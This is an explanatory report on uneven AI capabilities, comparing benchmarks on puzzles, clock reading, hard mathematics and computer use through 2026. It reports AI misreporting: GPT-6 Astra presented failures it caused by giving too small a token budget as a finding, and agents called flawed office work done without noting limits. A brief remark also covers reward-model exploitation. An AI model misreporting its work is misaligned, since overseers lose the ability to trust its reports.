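Every model did better on the famous puzzles than on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Many wrong answers included steps from the solution to the original puzzle, and some repeated that solution almost exactly.

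To test whether the models were bad at the altered problems whatever the wording, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a different setting but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans, and whenever two fans of different teams met, both switched to the third team.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
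| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better once the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, which is good evidence that memorisation caused some of the errors. It doesn't explain all of them, since changing the setting recovered 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o had lost but only nine of o1's 27. o3 did no worse on these 64 easy versions than on the originals, so the problem was already shrinking in 2025.

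In late 2026, strong models still sometimes solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one they were given, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes accounted for 8% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. People can accept false premises too. When one question mentioned an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

Malek and colleagues also generated problems that can be made longer without requiring any new idea, such as counting words, planning trips and evaluating logical formulas. In one task, a model had to pick which of four assignments of true and false made a formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right every time when the formulas were up to four levels deep and used up to 16 variables. It was right 73% of the time at eight levels and 35% at twelve, where guessing would score 25%. Malek and colleagues think small errors at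 each step accumulate. They describe the tasks as tedious but easy for people. That is questionable for a formula twelve levels deep, especially since people found logical deduction so difficult in Kelly's study. The altered puzzles are better evidence of jaggedness because their answers are meant to be obvious.

### Reading a clock

In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best models still misread most clocks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses this contrast as an example of jaggedness.

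Most of the clock scores come from ClockBench, a benchmark with 180 designs of analogue clock. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that when Alek Safar launched it in September 2025, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for five people. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 High had reached 50.6%, and Stanford HAI puts the human score at 90.1%. Illingworth reports that the best model's score had risen to 66.7% by September 2026. Anyone who took the first result as proof of a lasting limitation would have been badly wrong within a year, though the best model still scored lower than people.

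The models' mistakes were also much larger. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models. Errors that large might come from confusing the hour hand with the minute hand.

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) also found that many models often answered "10:10" whatever the clock showed. GPT-5 did so on more than 20% of real-world clock images, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 73%. Very few clocks in the test showed that time, but watches in advertisements traditionally do. Models that draw clocks can also default to 10:10, and *It's Always 10:10* (2026) has a separate error category for cases where the prompt gave another time.

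Models designed to reason for longer did not always read clocks better. On an older, undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B came first with 39.4%, while the Thinking version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High 11.1%. The paired versions may differ in more than the amount of reasoning, but the results are consistent with Humanity's First Exam, in which reasoning helped vision slightly.

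Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading similar clocks, but not real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Results also differ between tests. Before ClockBench existed, GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a different test of clocks and gauges, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. That is about four times the best score at ClockBench's launch. A high score on one set of clocks is therefore weak evidence about others, and forecasts about clock reading need to name the test.

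### An index of jaggedness

Individual examples like clocks and mugs can't show whether models are becoming more or less jagged overall. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number to measure overall jaggedness.

They first convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average. They then clip the z-scores, replacing anything above an upper limit C or below −C with the limit itself. They suggest C = 3. This prevents one extreme ability, such as a computer's speed at arithmetic, from dominating the result. If x is the model's score on a task, and μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, the clipped score is

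z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ − mean of z′)² ]

The index measures only how uneven a model's abilities are, so readers also need to look at the average. A model that is one standard deviation better than people at everything has an index of zero, and so does a model that is one standard deviation worse at everything.

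Morris and colleagues use two tasks as examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with a maximum score of 15, the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the human mean was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME score | AIME z-score | ARC score | ARC z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
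| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the visual score improved much more than the mathematical one. Morris and colleagues describe the drop as Gemini becoming smoother.

The maximum score on AIME makes that interpretation doubtful. A perfect 15 gives a z-score of (15 − 6.24) / 3.5, or about 2.50, and no model can go higher however good it is at mathematics. Even with a perfect AIME score, Gemini 3 Pro's visual score of 75% would have given it an index of (2.50 − 0.47) / 2, or about 1.01, still well below 1.50. The improvement on the visual puzzles therefore guaranteed a fall in the index, whatever had happened to the model's mathematical ability, so this pair of tests could not have shown the two skills moving further apart.

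The z-scores also depend on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematical score with those of AIME takers, strong students who qualified through an earlier competition, and count them as experts. They compare the visual score with an ordinary human average. Comparing both scores with the general public would raise the mathematical z-score and make both models look more jagged. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method and do not endorse these two benchmarks.

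A harder mathematics test would raise the ceiling, but clipping imposes a second one. With C = 3, a model with Gemini 3 Pro's visual score could not have an index above about 1.26, however much its mathematics improved. A model more than three standard deviations above people on every task would have an index of exactly zero, even if it was only slightly past that point at reading clocks and far better than any human at mathematics.

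## Hard mathematics compared with computer and tool use

A single number for jaggedness can't show which skills are ahead or by how much. Researchers have run two benchmarks on successive models since 2024, making it possible to track mathematics and computer use over the same years.

The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 consists of 43 exceptionally difficult problems from the set. Each answer is a number or another object that a program can check, so models don't have to write out a proof.

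OSWorld, which a University of Hong Kong lab and its partners released in April 2024, tests how well models use a computer. The model gets an instruction and a computer running Linux, and a program checks the state of the machine when the model has finished. One task is to copy the last two slides of a presentation, and another is to make the background of a picture green. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), by Abhyankar and colleagues, recorded how people do all 369 original tasks. Most need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, and people in the first OSWorld study took a median of about two minutes per task.

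The mathematics scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The computer-use scores come from *OSWorld* and, for later models working only through the screen, from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

| Date | FrontierMath Tier 4 | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | (not yet released) | 12% |
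| Late 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 63% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| March 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 72% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| August–September 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | 86% (Claude Fable 5) |

Percentage scores were much higher for computer use than for mathematics until the summer of 2026, but the mathematics problems take a specialist days, while the computer tasks take a student two minutes. Comparing the two fields therefore requires a common unit of difficulty, and the best attempt so far uses the time a task takes a person.

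### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see many of the problems, which might have inflated its models' scores. On Tier 4, however, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (55% solved) than on the others (25%), though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

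Contest mathematics fell earlier. Gemini Deep Think's olympiad gold came in July 2025, and AI systems reached perfect scores in 2026.

Olympiad and FrontierMath problems have known answers. First Proof, a project run by a team of mathematicians, is closer to research because expert graders read whole proofs. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, describes the second round, held in June 2026 with ten problems. The best entrant, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, got six or seven right, depending on how strictly one treats flaws the graders thought were easy to fix. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The systems also produced a lot of worthless text, which experts had to read to find the good proofs.

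Five months later, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checkers the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional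 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Ordinary mathematicians have taken up AI tools quickly. Epoch AI found acknowledgments of AI use in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026 and in 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

### Tool calls, screens and a small shop

Of all kinds of tool use, plain tool calls have always fit the description "weak" least well. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath set-up, a model has to run its calculations by calling a Python tool, which keeps no memory between calls, and submit its answer through another tool. A model that scores 98% makes those calls correctly almost every time.

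Tool calls are harder when a model has to make them while talking with a user who wants something done. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), where one model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline and a second model plays the customer. The agent has to look up orders or bookings, follow a written company policy, and make changes through tool calls. The researchers then compare the company's database with the state it should be in. They introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task on all k tries, because an agent should handle a refund properly every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop its chance of completing the same task on all eight tries was under 25%.

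In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and 82% on the retail tasks. These scores are averages over single tries, so they are weaker evidence of repeated success than results from the original test. Even so, GPT-5.2 failed too rarely on the telecom tasks to be very inconsistent there, though it could be on the retail tasks.

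When OSWorld launched in 2024, people scored 72.36% and the best model scored 12.24%. Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, and an agent that can also write code at 90.2%, each from a single run. These models did not take quite the same test as the people, because XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark, fixed more than 300 issues in July 2025, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. People would probably do better on the corrected tasks too. It seems safe to say that the best models have caught up with the students who took the original test, but not that they are 14 points better.

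Finishing a long job takes more than making correct tool calls, and the clearest early evidence came from *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could search the web, write emails, keep notes, chat with customers and set prices. It easily found suppliers for unusual requests. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. None of these mistakes involved a badly formed tool call or a missed click, but the shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money.

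### A common unit

In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a comparison across nine benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally measured time horizons on software tasks by timing skilled people and then running the models. For other fields, the comparison relied on scores that others had already published.

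The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on how long the task takes a person. If t is that time and h is the model's horizon,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its own software tasks. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

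For benchmarks that publish separate scores for easy and hard questions, METR could estimate h and β together. OSWorld published only an overall percentage, so METR assumed β was 0.6 there too and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. If every task on a test takes a person two minutes, a model that scores 40% has a horizon of 1.25 minutes, and one that scores 80% has a horizon of about 10 minutes. When METR tried this shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the proper estimates and always within a factor of two.

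| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Within the first group, the horizon doubled about every three months on contest mathematics and about every four months on METR's software tasks. Video questions had no useful horizon because longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models than short ones.

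METR describes computer use as about two years behind. The growth rates are consistent with this, since a 50-fold increase requires between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. A forecaster who accepted the trend in July 2025 would have expected weak computer use to be temporary, with systems progressing from two-minute jobs to jobs of an hour or two by mid-2027.

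The comparison also shows that a horizon in one field is a poor guide to performance in another. Epoch AI notes that a similar calculation for chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost no other intellectual work.

### How fair the comparison is

Epoch AI inspected all 361 OSWorld tasks in general use and found serious errors in about 10%. In one, the instruction is to find cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th", but the scoring program also requires a noon pick-up time, which isn't in the instruction. Many other instructions are ambiguous. Two Epoch AI staff members disagreed about whether a request to "align" a text box meant moving the box or the words inside it. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

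Errors of this kind are much too small to explain the gap. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model that scores 40% overall has solved 44% of the rest. In the two-minute example, counting only the possible tasks raises the model's horizon by about a quarter, from 1.25 minutes to 1.54, but the gap is a factor of 40 or more. FrontierMath also had more errors than OSWorld. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems in June 2026, so GPT-6 Astra's 98% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% come from noticeably different versions of the test.

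Some of OSWorld's other faults make models seem better at using a mouse than they are. Epoch AI found that a model can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands, without using the graphical interface, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. A model that is good at programming can therefore raise its OSWorld score without getting better at using a screen.

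The human times aren't equivalent either. METR timed professionals on its software tasks, while the OSWorld times come from students, some of whom were probably learning the programs as they went. For contest mathematics, a METR researcher estimated how long each question should take a strong entrant. Experienced office workers would presumably finish the OSWorld tasks faster, and using their times would make the models' computer-use horizons even shorter.

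The number of steps a model is allowed and the extra software it is given affect scores more than broken tasks do. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 23.0% by itself in July 2025 and 51.0% when a small second model found where to click. In the two-minute example, this addition would multiply o3's horizon by about four. The public scores METR used came from a mixture of set-ups like these, whereas on its own software tasks METR had given models as much computation as they could use. An evenly matched comparison might well have shown a gap of 10 or 20 instead of 40 to 100.

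METR's comparison used public models for both mathematics and tool use, but popular comparisons often don't. Howlett reports that in the pilot round of First Proof in February 2026, companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold. The organisers therefore admitted only public models to the second round. A theorem proved by an unreleased system and the failures of a public agent come from two different systems, possibly a generation apart.

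Headlines also tend to combine the best results of several companies, but a model's relative strengths depend partly on who trained it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on indices that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 led on software with 167, and Anthropic's models had usually been better at software than at mathematics relative to their overall scores.

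The two fields also count success differently. A theorem needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first, provided that a checker can recognise the correct one. Epoch AI's two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 illustrate how much this can matter. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so only four were solved both times. The score is 17% if one success is enough and about 8% if a problem must be solved in both runs.

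Computer use can also benefit from repeated tries, but less easily. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, scored 62.6% on OSWorld with one try per task and 69.9% when it made ten tries and chose the best. This method works on a test machine that researchers can reset, but not when an agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Requiring higher reliability shortens horizons in every field. Epoch AI points out that the best models in early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks at 50% reliability, but only 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives less than a minute, though METR warns that it has too few short tasks to measure that properly. Part of the apparent contrast in 2025 therefore came from comparing the best results in mathematics with office work held to the standard an employer would expect. This objection applies much less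 to the recent results, because a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 no longer succeeds only occasionally.

### What has closed since

The gap between hard mathematics and computer use has closed for short jobs in familiar programs. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and could only click and type. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, the best four models scored between 99.5% and 100%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found no fair one that separated the top models on browser use.

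The remaining errors differ from those of 2024. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited in December 2026, five lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen, which fits the finding in Humanity's First Exam that models are now weakest at seeing on easy tasks. The models were also poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation.

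The scores give partial credit for each correct item, so a model can score 98% even if fewer than 98% of its files were perfect. Working through the screen is also still an expensive way for a model to do office work. When Artificial Analysis let the models use code on the same files instead, the top models scored two to three points higher at a third to a half of the cost. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code.

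Jobs that take a person an hour or more are still far from solved. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 much longer tasks. About 70% of them take people over an hour, and Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the best entry, Claude Opus 5, passed every checkpoint on 44% of the tasks and averaged 78% with partial credit, so it earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish. A customer who wanted the whole job done would have had to find and complete the missing parts.

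The leaderboard lists neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may do better than those listed. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are almost certainly partial-credit scores, since Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 63% with partial credit and 27% when only full completion counts.

Allowing more steps helps some models but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks with a limit of 150 steps and 13.9% with 500, whereas GPT-5.5 completed 13% with either. Snorkel AI reports that even the best agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, whatever the step limit. They lost track of things that had changed since they last looked, repeated work, or carried on with outdated plans.

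Under METR's formula, completing 44% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks would correspond to a horizon of about an hour and a quarter, if every task took the median 1.6 hours and β were again 0.6. In March 2025, the computer-use horizon would have been about two minutes, if it was 50 times shorter than the 100 minutes typical of software and reasoning. Claude Opus 5 was available by August 2026, which would mean the horizon doubled about every three or four months, slightly faster than METR's trend. The estimate combines two different tests and an assumed slope, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

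Time horizons on software tasks also grew in the meantime. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best models were near that limit, the horizon for software was still more than ten times that for computer use. The old comparison therefore still largely holds, though all its numbers are out of date. Agents can now do the two-minute tasks they used to fail, but they still fail much longer ones.

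Paid work adds difficulties that neither OSWorld nor FrontierMath contains. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from their own institute, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have gone back for revision. The models did better on well-defined parts, such as coding and data analysis, than on parts that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

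The conclusion held for newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the institute's standard. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. That description fits the model's written work, but the model clearly still makes simple errors when it has to read an image.

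Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because a model had become good enough at it. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say the institute now partly automates this step in its daily work.

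## Why mathematics ran ahead

In early 2025, the essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It That People Do?* quoted the AI researcher Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. The essay's explanation was that AI is easiest to train on tasks where success is easy to measure. Less than two years later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis. Ease of measurement is still the usual explanation for the lead in mathematics. Others point to the training data, weak perception, a reliance on familiar patterns, or mistaken human ideas about which tasks are hard, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

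### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, gets a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. A score that a program can compute, for instance by checking an answer or running a test, is called a verifiable reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rule for mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

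Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The training program stores the answer, 24, and has the model attempt the problem eight times. Each attempt consists of some reasoning followed by a number in a box. The program checks only the number, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common method called GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

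If attempts that double-check a calculation are right more often, double-checking becomes more common, without anyone having to tell the model what good reasoning looks like. The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the average. The problems therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can do, and people have written mathematics problems at every level from primary school to research. One weakness is that a right answer earns full credit even if the argument for it is wrong. For proofs written in Lean, a program can check the argument too.

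The feedback is also fast. Each of Yin's training runs scored 60 batches of 1,024 answers, or about 61,000 answers, in around three hours on eight graphics processors. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about five years of full-time work to score that many.

Open-ended work is harder to train on because it is hard to score. A decision about which research direction to pursue may take a year to show results, and those results depend on luck and on everything the researchers did afterwards. Nobody can repeat that year eight times and compare the outcomes. Developers often score answers with a reward model instead, a second network that learns from people's preferences to predict how much they would like an answer. This is fast, but training can teach the main model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

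Agents that use tools are an intermediate case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that the difficulty of verifying what an agent did often limits training more than the agent's ability does. For example, a checker that relies on an old copy of a web page may reward an agent for confidently reporting an outdated fact, and one that relies on an inaccurate log may reward an action that never took place.

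The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up.

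In METR's November 2026 results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, and describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

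METR had seen a similar contrast within a single model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

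These results show that models are worse at judgement, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people often confuse the two. One of its examples is LMCA, a set of over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which tests how closely a model's ratings match those of experts. Scores have risen steadily for three years. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year ago and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Todd seems right that a lack of checkable answers doesn't stop progress. It is harder to tell how much this slows progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

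Checkable answers in mathematics also can't fully explain why computer use fell behind, because much of computer use is checkable too. OSWorld scores every task with a program, and a tool call is even easier to check. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that checks each call's format and, for many tasks, compares the call with a known correct one. Training on whole computer tasks is slower than training on mathematics because each attempt needs a running machine and many steps, and a single score at the end doesn't show which click was wrong. This makes training more expensive, but the same training loop still applies.

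### What people have written down

Another possible cause is the supply of training data. A textbook solution shows most of the work in order, using words and symbols that a language model can read. Someone who reformats a spreadsheet leaves behind only the finished spreadsheet. A manual may list which menus to open, but it rarely records what the screen looked like before each click or how the user recovered from a mistake. A training set made up mostly of text would therefore contain many more complete examples of mathematics than of people using software.

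Yin and colleagues found indirect evidence that models learn a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins. Before any post-training, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 already solved 71.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions. Training on mathematics problems with a program checking the answers raised this to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model without reference answers, raised it to 79.2%. Training on 1,000 prompts produced nearly all of the gain that 5,000 did. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned most of the necessary mathematics from text, and that either kind of training helped it apply that mathematics. Alternatively, Yin and colleagues suggest, the reward model may recognise some signs of correct reasoning.

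Written mathematics can't explain all of the progress, however. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checked answers raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.0% to 55.7%. The training used problems and their final answers, without worked solutions. Much of the world's written mathematics was also available to developers years before models could do well in contests, though it may have prepared models for this training.

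Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that, for most tasks, developers can already provide as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime. People learn to use a new program from very few examples, so a shortage of recordings matters only because AI systems learn less efficiently than the brain. A better learning algorithm could remove the disadvantage without new recordings.

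Developers can also create the missing examples. The tool-use study starts with a task whose correct call and answer are known, then adds irrelevant tools or noisy results that leave the answer unchanged. Each change produces a new exercise that a program can still check. This may work less well for images, since models trained on 5,000 artificial clocks did not get better at reading clocks in real photographs.

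### Perception

Operating a program through its window requires a model to see, but most contest mathematics doesn't. A model first converts an image into numbers, then reasons about it largely by writing text. If the conversion loses the position of a small button, more reasoning can't reliably recover it. This would explain why most wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were visual errors, and why extra reasoning did little to fix them. It also fits with o3's OSWorld score more than doubling when a second model found where to click, while o3 still decided what to do.

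Poor visual perception is a convincing explanation for failures on short computer tasks, but it has little to do with other weaknesses. METR's philosophical arguments involve no visual input. Better perception would not have stopped the model that ran Anthropic's shop from selling metal cubes at a loss, and it would only partly help the agents in OSWorld 2.0 that carried on with outdated plans.

### Familiar patterns

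A model may also do well on problems that resemble its training data and badly on others, even when the others are easier. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrated this with the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. Each "sentence" listed the 16 squares of a starting board and then the tile to move at each step. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards, and a small GPT network learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

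The network solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because the test boards were new and the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

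Accuracy was close to perfect on well-scrambled boards but collapsed on easy ones, because almost all random boards are well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would probably contain none. Every solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the training data included a million such positions. But they appeared after a long list of earlier moves, and almost never as starting boards. A person who understood the goal of the puzzle could ignore the earlier moves.

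The experiment shows that a model can excel at hard cases and still fail at easy ones. Similarly, large commercial models sometimes answered the altered chameleon puzzle with the solution to the famous version. But those models were trained on a very wide range of subjects, including many easy problems, so they should have fewer gaps than a network trained only on scrambled boards. A developer who knew about Bhatia's gap could probably close it by adding easy boards to the training data.

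A model's familiarity with a kind of problem explains surprising failures better than surprising successes. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has found, although it may be able to combine familiar steps in a new way. Familiarity can explain why mathematics in particular did well only if mathematics was especially familiar, and that depends on the training data.

### A misleading scale of difficulty

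The contrast between mathematics and computer use may seem strange only because people misjudge how hard each one is. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic version of this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but they could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving sensing and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain now does both so well that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. On this view, mathematics feels difficult because human brains are poorly adapted to it, and it may not be difficult in itself.

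This fits the results of Humanity's First Exam, in which people found counting objects easy and logical deduction hard, while models showed the reverse. Erdil uses the idea as a forecasting rule, expecting AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has a large data advantage and where evolution has not given people especially efficient methods. In March 2025, Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be exposed to automation despite its difficulty. The mathematical results since then support the prediction, though models were already improving quickly at mathematics when Erdil made it.

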